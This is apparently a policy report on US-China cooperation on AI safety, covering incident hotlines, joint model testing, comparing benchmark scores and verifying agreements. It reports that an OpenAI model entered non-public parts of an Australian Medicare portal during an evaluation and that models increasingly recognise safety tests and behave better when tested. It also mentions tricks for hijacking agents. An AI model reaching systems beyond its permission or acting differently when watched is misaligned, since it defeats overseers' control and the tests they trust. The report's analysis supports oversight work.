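The two governments' interests overlap most on weapons and terrorism, but exchanging tests on these subjects could also reveal the most. For example, it might show a rival how a government's experts test for biological weapons. The safest subjects to share, such as general frameworks for managing risk, seem less urgent.

The two sides can partly manage this problem by sharing some parts of a topic and withholding others. On biological weapons, they could agree on how much help from a model is too much and which DNA orders companies should screen, while keeping their test questions and elicitation methods secret. Casper and colleagues also recommend shared filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. Such filters take an ability away from a model, so they should do little to strengthen a rival, although a detailed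 list of what to remove could guide someone looking for dangerous knowledge.

Casper and colleagues consider filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release, so it would be especially useful for open-weight models. Semafor reported in May that Bessent aimed to keep models away from non-state actors, a goal that fits closed models much better. Two governments could exchange general standards for protecting weights from theft, provided they left out details that would help a thief. But no such standard can protect a model that its developer has published. For China's leading models, the American request therefore amounts to asking companies to test more before release or to publish less.

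The table combines these judgements about risk with the evidence that both countries are interested. The ratings are approximate.

| Topic | Risk of strengthening the rival | Evidence of shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI incidents and reporting procedures | Low | Strong: both governments have announced an incident channel |
| Risk-management frameworks and danger thresholds | Low, but trusted systems may spread faster | Moderate: developers in both countries have signed safety commitments |
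| Tests of reliability and bias | Low, with the same concern about wider use | Strong in policy documents, less visible in official talks |
| Verification research | Low for claims about known properties, higher where it involves chip designs | Moderate: scientists on both sides want it, but governments have said little |
| Safeguards against biological and other weapons | Low for thresholds and DNA screening, moderate or higher for test questions and elicitation | Strong: among the leading topics in Kimmel's poll |
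| Tests of hacking skill | Moderate or higher, because they can serve as training material | Strong for defence, weak for sharing the tests themselves |
| Shared computing for safety research | Moderate | Weak: support comes mainly from researchers and a UN advisory body |
| Interpretability | Low for published work, unpredictable in the long run | Moderate: documents from both countries express concern about opaque algorithms |
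| Training on human ratings | High for unpublished methods, low for the basic technique, which is public | Weak: neither government has publicly asked for it |

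## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

Reporting AI incidents carries little risk of strengthening a rival, and the United States and China have both promised a channel for it. The channel's main purpose is to keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, worries that defensive AI could react automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack. The country whose AI reacted could use a hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

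In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the planned channel as a confidence-building measure. It is voluntary, would not limit what either country builds, and has no means of enforcement or verification.

### What the two governments have to settle

Suppose engineers at an American company discover that one of their AI agents has broken into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Someone has to decide whether to report it through the channel, so the governments need a definition of a reportable incident. The definition should surely cover an agent that breaks into a network on its own, but it is less clear whether it should cover a criminal's use of a downloaded model or a near miss. The governments also need a threshold for reporting. If they had to report every misstep by an agent, the important warnings would get lost, but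 if the threshold were too high, a warning would come only when the damage was plain.

The company's report then has to reach named staff who are on duty day and night and authorized to send a message without waiting for a minister. A fixed message format saves time in translation and limits what the sender reveals. It might cover which model was involved, which systems it entered, whether it is still active, whether a person ordered the operation, and what the sender has done to stop it. The first message must go out within a set time, even if it is incomplete.

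An authentication code lets the receiver confirm that a message came from the other government. Recognising an official's voice is not enough, because AI can imitate it. A message with a valid code could still be false. Both sides also need to agree on how the receiver will respond. At a minimum, the receiver would confirm that the message had arrived, pass it to the people defending the network, and send back questions.

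*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes a shorter list from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University: designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the two countries can set these up before they trust each other, because they only have to accept that they share vulnerabilities.

By early December 2026, the two governments had made very little of this public.

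| Part | Public position |
|---|---|
| Definition | Incidents involving the sender's own models, according to Bessent; no list of events |
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents; no criteria |
| Staff | No office named on either side |
| Message format | Nothing |
| Time limit | Bessent expects prompt notice; no number of hours |
| Authentication | Nothing |
| Response | Nothing |

Bessent's speech of 10 November gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions the channel. Officials may have settled more in private. They would have good reason to keep authentication codes secret, but less reason to hide the definition of an incident, because companies would need to know it to report one.

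According to EconoTimes's summary, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents call for a warning or what each should do after one, so either could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Even choosing staff for the channel will be awkward. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, is formally responsible for AI. The United States has no equivalent office. It divides responsibility for AI among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, while the Treasury has led the talks with Beijing. A Treasury official can negotiate a channel with He Lifeng, but is an odd choice to judge at short notice whether an intrusion into a power grid was an accident.

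### The lines between Washington and Moscow

The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The hotline carried text by teleprinter rather than speech. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated, which avoided the misunderstandings of a hurried conversation through interpreters. Operators enciphered the messages with matching tapes and sent test messages every hour to detect faults quickly.

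The Washington-Moscow hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for an American entry into the war. The message explained something they could already see, as most AI incident reports are meant to do.

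When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they let their leaders decide when to use it. A 1971 agreement required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. An AI channcould likewise require governments to report incidents based on what they might lead to, even if they have done little damage so far.

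The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine business. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure link, open at all hours, for notifications under arms control agreements. Duty officers exchange short formatted messages, for example about a coming missile test. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. In October 2016, the Obama administration reportedly used them to send a warning about Russian interference in the American election, so a channel for explaining accidents can also be used to make accusations.

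Routine messages keep the staff in practice, but they depend on agreements that require them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Washington and Beijing have no AI treaty that requires regular messages, so they would have to create some for practice.

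Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit, thinks short formatted messages would also help by making governments work out technical and organisational questions before filling them in. But Al-Sayed sees a basic flaw in the comparison with the centres, which report what governments do with their own weapons, whereas companies build the most advanced AI. American regulation is light, and some recent hacking incidents became known only when the companies reported them. A government can't report what its companies haven't told it, so Al-Sayed considers such a channel pointless without domestic regulation.

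### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have a hotline between their leaders, agreed in 1998, and another between their defence ministries, opened in 2008. Neither has a good record. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was for spying, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and Beijing refused.

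The equipment worked in 2023, but China's defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. AsiaOne reports a deeper explanation from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer. She adds that junior officers have no power to act on their own.

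An unanswered call would matter more in an AI incident than it did for a balloon, because an automated exchange of cyberattacks could leave each government only minutes to decide. One partial remedy would be to have the duty officer who answers only confirm receipt and pass the message on, which doesn't require a decision from the leadership. The officer on the sending side is harder to help, since admitting to an accident is itself a political act. No procedure will help if a government refuses contact as a form of protest.

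The September summit also produced a promise of a memorandum on military crisis communication. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. A separate line might reach the right officers faster. But the other side could mistake a company's runaway AI agent for a military operation, so civilian and military staff would at least have to share their messages with each other.

### A test case: the Australian Medicare portal

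On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching the cost of Australian health care during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 13 days later.

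The harm appears to have been small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the files contained aggregated statistics, the model had not accessed any individual's medical data, and the impact was "relatively minor". But he called the delay in reporting unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A government taskforce is examining whether the access was illegal.

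Under the US-China plan, Washington would report incidents involving American models, but it would have had no obvious reason to tell Beijing about one involving an Australian portal. The case would test the plan if the portal were Chinese.

Whether anyone would have sent a message then depends on the reporting threshold. The incident would not meet a threshold based on the harm done, and it probably would not meet the one in the September American proposal, which covered incidents that threaten national security. A rule covering any AI system that enters another government's non-public systems without a person's instruction would clearly apply to OpenAI's model. Governments could disagree about whether Jiang's proposed protections for energy, finance and health care apply, since a statistics service belongs to the health system but treats no patients.

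A rule based on the kind of event seems better than one based on harm, because the victim doesn't know at first how far an intruder will go. Such a rule would cover many small incidents, so the governments might want two speeds of reporting. A case like Medicare could be reported in an ordinary notice within days. An intrusion into a power grid or a military network would need an immediate alert, even before anyone knew the cause. Al-Sayed explains that this second kind is so urgent because civilian and nuclear command networks can be entangled, and the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks.

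Reporting the intrusion to a Chinese agency would also have been difficult. OpenAI would have had to inform an American office, which would have informed a Chinese one, which would have informed the agency that ran the portal. Neither government has named its office. In the real case, OpenAI contacted the Australian agency directly. That route is shorter, but an American company that used it in China would be reporting its own intrusion to a foreign government, perhaps without telling Washington.

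The 84 days between the access and the notice would exceed almost any time limit. A sensible rule would start the clock when the company discovers the intrusion, because if the clock started with the intrusion itself, the company could break the rule before it knew that anything had happened. Starting at discovery does give more time to a company that watches its agents carelessly, so the rule would also require the company to state both dates, which would let the other side see how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed. Officials can be slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that reveal delays in Canberra.

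Neither side would have had all the evidence. The portal's records could show what the model did, but only OpenAI's could show what its engineers had asked it to do. OpenAI says its model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account does not confirm this, and investigators were still examining it in September. If the server had been in Beijing, Chinese officials might have found unexplained files on it and received an American message that did not mention them. They would then have had good reason to doubt the rest of the message. A sender should therefore separate what it knows from what it has not yet checked.

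A second case from 2026 would fit the planned channel badly. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays a CNN report that US forces prepared that spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report that wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. Feng's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the account is CNN's.

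The chatbot didn't break into anything or harm anyone in China, so a definition of incidents based on intrusions would not cover this case, even though it nearly led to a military confrontation. If the boarding had gone ahead, an American message blaming a chatbot would have been true but hard to believe. A channel that also carried questions might have helped earlier by letting American officials ask about the cargo, although asking would have revealed that they had intelligence on the ship.

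### When would a rival believe the message?

A government that has launched a cyberattack has an obvious reason to call it an accident. The receiver therefore has to ask how much more often it would get such a message after a real accident than after an attack. Let *a* be the chance of an attack before the message arrives, *h* the chance that an honest sender reports an accident, and *f* the chance that an attacker falsely does so. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence,

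*chance of attack after the message = a × f / (a × f + (1 − a) × h)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident is equally likely to be an attack or an accident, and that an honest sender reports an accident 90% of the time. If attackers would falsely report an accident 60% of the time, a report lowers the chance that the incident was an attack only from 50% to 40%. If they would do so 10% of the time, a report lowers that chance to 10%.

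The receiver's earlier suspicions matter as well:

| Chance of attack before the message | After it, if attackers lie 60% of the time | After it, if attackers lie 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 73% | 31% |

In a period of high tension, even a fairly trustworthy message leaves almost a one-in-three chance of an attack, which may be too high for a general whose own systems are at risk.

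Silence is also evidence of an attack, and it is more alarming when the channel is trusted, because the receiver expects an honest sender to have reported by then. Suppose the receiver starts with a 50% estimate that it is under attack, and attackers send a false report 10% of the time. If honest senders report in time 90% of the time, silence raises the estimate to 90%. If they do so only 30% of the time, silence raises it to just 56%. Two governments that advertise a fast channel and then run it slowly could therefore make a crisis worse. Given Freeman's account of how slowly Chinese officials can respond, American officials should be wary of treating a few hours of silence as strong evidence of an attack.

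To make false reports rarer, the governments could ask a sender to explain how its agent got in, hand over any passwords it took and list the files it left behind. An attacker would not want to do this because it would lose its access, while an honest sender would give up little that it values. Either could easily offer a general assurance of good intentions, so that should hardly change the receiver's mind.

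### What a report gives away

The most convincing reports also reveal the most to the rival. An explanation of how an AI agent got into a network shows what the agent can do, and perhaps which flaw in widely used software it exploited. If the sender's own power companies use the same software, the report also points to a weakness in their systems. The time the developer took to notice the intrusion helps the rival judge how well the sender's developers monitor their systems.

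If candour could harm a government, it will report a smaller share of its real accidents, *h*. If honest reports became as rare as false ones, the receiver could learn nothing from a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that omit sensitive details. In an incident channel, the first message could give only the affected system, the time and whether the operation is still going on. The sender could add the route of entry once its engineers had repaired the flaw, or immediately if the victim needed it to stop the damage.

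Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok quote, considers the channel readily achievable but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. Companies would still seek an advantage, and their governments would still have security concerns.

### Practice before a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit whose CATALINK project proposes a resilient global communications system to keep conflicts from starting or escalating. Resilience is especially relevant to AI incidents because an AI-driven cyberattack could disable the ordinary networks officials would use to explain it.

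Regular use would build some of that habit. The two governments could follow the example of the hourly tests of 1963 and have duty officers exchange a short message every day, which would expose faults and teach each side how quickly the other normally answers. They could also rehearse with invented incidents. A version of the Medicare case with the portal in China would make a good first exercise. Much of the case is already public, so neither side would have to reveal a new weakness to find out whether its officials agree on what to report and by when.

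## How could rivals test AI models together?

Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, while an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could share only these methods or much more.

### From published methods to joint testing

| What the parties do | What a party reveals | Who learns it |
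|---|---|---|
| Publish testing methods | How it tests, in general terms | Everyone |
| Agree on a common protocol | Which tests it trusts and how it draws out a model's abilities | The other side's testers |
| Test their own models and exchange summaries | Roughly what its models can do | The other government, and perhaps its companies |
| Test each other's public models | Its test questions, if it uses the developer's servers; nothing, if it runs a downloaded copy | The developer |
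| Test a model together in one place | Questions, tools and working habits; for the host, also access to the model | The testers on the other side |

Publishing a method requires no partner. In November 2026 NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to uplift studies, and asked for public comments by 22 February. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), released the same month, sets out a way of managing the risks of open-weight models. Its contributors work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety. Testers in each country can read and comment on the other's document without meeting.

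A common protocol is more demanding, because the two sides have to agree on which questions to ask, how many attempts to allow and how to grade the answers. They could start from NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by an international network of national testing bodies. It advises testers to grade every model by the same criteria, but not always to give every model the same prompt, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. It also suggests adjusting the prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting scores only on the rest. Fitting prompts to the same questions used for scoring can overstate what the model can do. To agree on these methods, the two sides have to discuss how to get a model to perform at its best, which is why evaluations carry more risk than most protocols.

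If each side tests its own models and sends the other a summary, the receiver has to trust the summary. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI Safety Institute, lists what a reader needs to judge a result: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. Even an honest summary can mislead. Z.ai used standard public tests to place GLM-5.2's coding ability between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It may not have exaggerated, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions CAISI had kept private.

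Testing a rival's public model requires no agreement, but it becomes cooperation if the testers send their findings to the developer before publishing them. Security researchers often do this with ordinary software flaws so the developer has time to fix them.

When rivals test a model together in one place, the visitors might only put questions to it, or they might also study its internal workings or retrain it. Deeper access gives more accurate results, but it also makes it easier to copy the design, steal the weights or tamper with the model. Britain and the United States, as allies, accepted such risks when they tested OpenAI's o1. Rivals could begin with an open-weight model from a third country, so that neither had to expose its own.

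### Why weapons tests are the hardest to share

A good test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain detailed questions and correct answers about building one. If the test leaked, it would serve as a manual, and it would stop working as a test because developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. ISED therefore recommends withholding such questions and sharing how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few invented examples.

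Even friendly institutions are cautious about sharing information with each other, and rivals could hardly expect better terms. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposes making some results public, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping some private. NTI (2026) describes a working group on biological evaluations whose members must not disclose confidential or operationally sensitive information at its meetings. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from their partners in the international network.

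The two countries could avoid part of the problem by using safe experiments in place of dangerous ones. Knight and Singer suggest that they discuss how to run laboratory studies of this kind, in which AI helps people with practical work. For example, each country could recruit people with little training, give half of them a chatbot and the other half ordinary reference books, and ask everyone to grow a harmless microbe used in teaching. The difference in success rates would measure how much the chatbot helped. The two countries could share the full design and all the results.

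The result is useful only to the extent that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one. Experts cannot compare the two closely without discussing the dangerous task, so each side would have to judge the resemblance privately. A harmless stand-in also measures a model's ability rather than its safeguards, since a model that helps with a classroom microbe might refuse to help with a pathogen.

Stand-ins are easier to build for hacking tests. ExploitBench, the public Chrome benchmark that UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3, uses only flaws that engineers have already repaired. The tester gives the model a vulnerable version of the software along with the repair, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Two governments could compare scores without revealing any flaw the other didn't know about. They would still learn how well each other's models attack software.

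### What national testing bodies have done together

The network behind the best-practice guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

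The network has run three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers led a pilot in November 2024 on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In February 2025 the members tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how they put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI models that graded the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others, so people had to check the grades.

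The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), participants translated English tasks into eight other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests with its own software, while France and South Korea also tried variations. This time two AI models graded the results, as a check on each other, and people again reviewed the grades. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

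These exercises mainly examined how to test models, so they provide little evidence about which models are safe. But they show that governments can divide up the work and run common tests without giving one another access to secret models. This is useful evidence for rivals, although the governments that took part were on friendly terms. The published lists of participants for the two 2025 exercises include neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers.

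The network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise. Its members completed the best-practice guide at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and they plan to write more guidance on agents. Smaller groups have continued with joint tests, including Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) and a test by Singapore and South Korea of whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

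China's testers can read the network's guide, but they had no part in writing it. CAISI (2026) has also promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust the results. Membership also matters for sensitive findings. ISED names the network's members as examples of bodies that could safely receive methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

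### American and Chinese tests of each other's models

CAISI has tested Chinese models repeatedly since 2025. It first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", as NIST reported, and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This gave Chinese developers little reason to read the findings as safety advice.

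CAISI's 2026 reports are drier and more useful to the companies concerned. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But none of the publicly known tricks for taking control of an agent worked on it, and it resisted new ones better than other Chinese models. Z.ai's engineers could act on these findings without contact between the two governments. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. In the autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its official tasks still include assessing "adversary" systems.

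In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception and self-replication. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Knight and Singer write that the laboratory identified biological and chemical risks in most of the models, but the laboratory said only that it could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning line for these weapons. It found that none had crossed a "red line" in any area. Its report cites Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, so adopting common tools would not be a large step for at least some Chinese testers.

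Chinese institutions have started several more testing efforts in 2026. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a new set of tests for frontier risks. CAICT, a government think tank, invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities are building an official benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers. These concerns are more ordinary than the weapons and hacking that CAISI emphasises, but it is easier for rivals to share findings about them. The Chinese government does not appear to have published a report on named American models like those CAISI publishes on Chinese ones.

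### Why two scores may not be comparable

Suppose an American model answers 60% of a set of 200 questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 66% of a similar set of 200. The Chinese model looks better, but either score could have been a few points higher or lower with a different choice of questions. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two scores would typically vary for this reason:

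*standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048*

The gap of 0.06 is about 1.2 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they conclude that a difference is real. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about one time in five. If the scores stayed the same, each model would have to answer about 500 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors.

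The two sides could learn more from 200 questions if they used the same ones and exchanged the results for each question. Suppose both models answered 110 correctly, the American model alone answered another 10 correctly, and the Chinese model alone answered another 22 correctly. The totals are still 60% and 66%, but the gap is now about 2.1 standard errors, because neither model could have been given easier questions than the other. The two sides could not calculate this from the totals alone.

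More questions do not help if the two sides test in different ways. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores fell by 5% to 10%, about as much as the whole gap in the example. CAISI's scores on one well-known software test also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and computing budgets. Even CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench have shifted, from 21.4% in early July to 24% in its joint report with UK AISI later that month.

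Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. UK AISI and CAISI let Kimi K3 attack their simulated company network ten times, and it completed the attack once. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who made only three attempts would have a 73% chance of seeing no successes.

The language of a test can also change the result. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. An American tester using English and a Chinese tester using Chinese could honestly report different behaviour from the same model.

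Rivals also have unequal access to the models. CAISI tested the abilities of the leading American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Chinese testers using the public versions, which have those safeguards on, would probably get lower scores on hacking tasks and underestimate what the models can do.

The choice of test can make the gap between Chinese and American models look large or small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record, while CAISI had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind. Both estimates could be right. On a hard science test that most leading models now nearly master, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 96%. On CAISI's private software test, the scores were 42% and 78%.

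A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which is the hardest problem to correct for. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that put models in fictional situations where something threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it nearly 80% of the time. If one model behaves better than another, the reason may only be that it recognises tests more often. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

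Some of the other differences are easier to find. Before comparing their own models, the two sides could each run the same open-weight model and check that their scores match, much as seismologists can calibrate their instruments with an explosion of known size. If they disagree about a model both can examine, they have no basis for comparing models that only one of them can see. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results before relying on its own copy of GLM-5.2.

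### What open-weight models change

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. It needed no permission, and Z.ai could not see the test questions. American testers can therefore use sensitive questions on a Chinese open-weight model without revealing them to the developer. A Chinese tester evaluating a closed American model would have to send the questions to an American company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services in China.

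A test may be incomplete even when the tester has the model's weights. A criminal might remove GLM-5.2's built-in refusals, but CAISI did not test the model that way, so its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The developer knows things outsiders would have to guess, such as what data it trained the model on and which faults it has already found.

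Outsiders mainly lack time. Once a company has published the weights, a test can do little more than warn defenders. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, after the model became available online but four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

Z.ai left a longer interval in August, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An observer quoted by the journalists Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Under an agreement between the two governments, Chinese testers could use intervals like this one to run an agreed protocol and send a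 summary to Washington before the release, or the company could let American testers try the model on its servers.

Beijing would probably want something in return. It could give Washington early access to Chinese open-weight models in exchange for summaries of the tests that American companies and CAISI run on closed models. Washington would learn of a dangerous model before its weights were released and could no longer be withdrawn, and Beijing would learn something about models it cannot download. Each government would still have to decide whether to believe what the other had sent.

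## How could each side check what the other says about its AI?

If Beijing sent Washington a summary of tests on a new Chinese model, American officials would want to know that the tests took place and that the company then released the same model. If the two governments agreed that neither would start a very large training run without telling the other, each would also want proof that the other's data centres had run none in secret. Inspecting the computers directly would be the simplest proof, but neither government would allow it, because the weights, code and data that inspectors would need to see are also what a rival would most like to steal.

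*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the host (the state or company under scrutiny) do the computing it declared? Does the declared model have the properties the agreement requires? Did the host's known data centres do any computing it didn't declare? Does the host have secret data centres? A host that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so it will choose the weakest.

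A country that says it tested a model only has to account for the work it declared. Showing that it did no large training run is much harder, because it has to show that it declared everything.

### Proof without disclosure

One simple check is already possible for open-weight models. A company can send its test results with a hash of the model it tested, a short string computed from the file that serves as its fingerprint. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can hash the download and compare the two. A match proves that the company released the model it hashed. It doesn't prove that the tests took place, but outsiders can then run their own.

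Closed models and secret training runs need a longer procedure, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) outlines. While a data centre runs, equipment computes hashes of its data, and the state hosting the centre gives the other state the hashes but keeps the data. Any change to the data would change the hash, so the host cannot alter its records later without being detected. The other state then picks some of the hashes, and the host has to put the matching data into a sealed data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm the match, run the agreed tests and release only the verdict, without showing the host the test questions or the other state the model.

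Friendly organisations have tried part of this. According to Lawfare, UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined jointly inspected a piece of code, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without any party revealing its data to the others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that engineers could build very secure facilities now, with proven technology. But RAND's design protects a model from outside thieves, while a shared facility would also have to protect each owner from the other.

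### Counting and locating chips

To rule out hidden data centres, a state would have to know where the other side's AI chips are. Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that nobody can copy in seconds. Baker and colleagues propose tracking them from the factory until they are destroyed. Owners would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would visit a random sample and check each chip's identity. Small users could be exempt.

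Cheats could evade a chip register by diverting chips before they were registered, or by reporting working chips as scrap. Older chips would be a problem even if their owners were honest, because any register would start with a large stock of chips whose history is uncertain. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. A register of chips inside China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, relays a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 through a cloud service on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

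Satellites can help find large data centres, but not those that their owners have put underground or disguised. Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, in which case the rules would have to cover small data centres too.

Counting chips reveals less sensitive information than most other methods, although a list of data centres could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Counting chips also needs little new technology, and IFP suggests that the US government could use chipmakers' sales records to start a chip registry.

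### Security features on the chips

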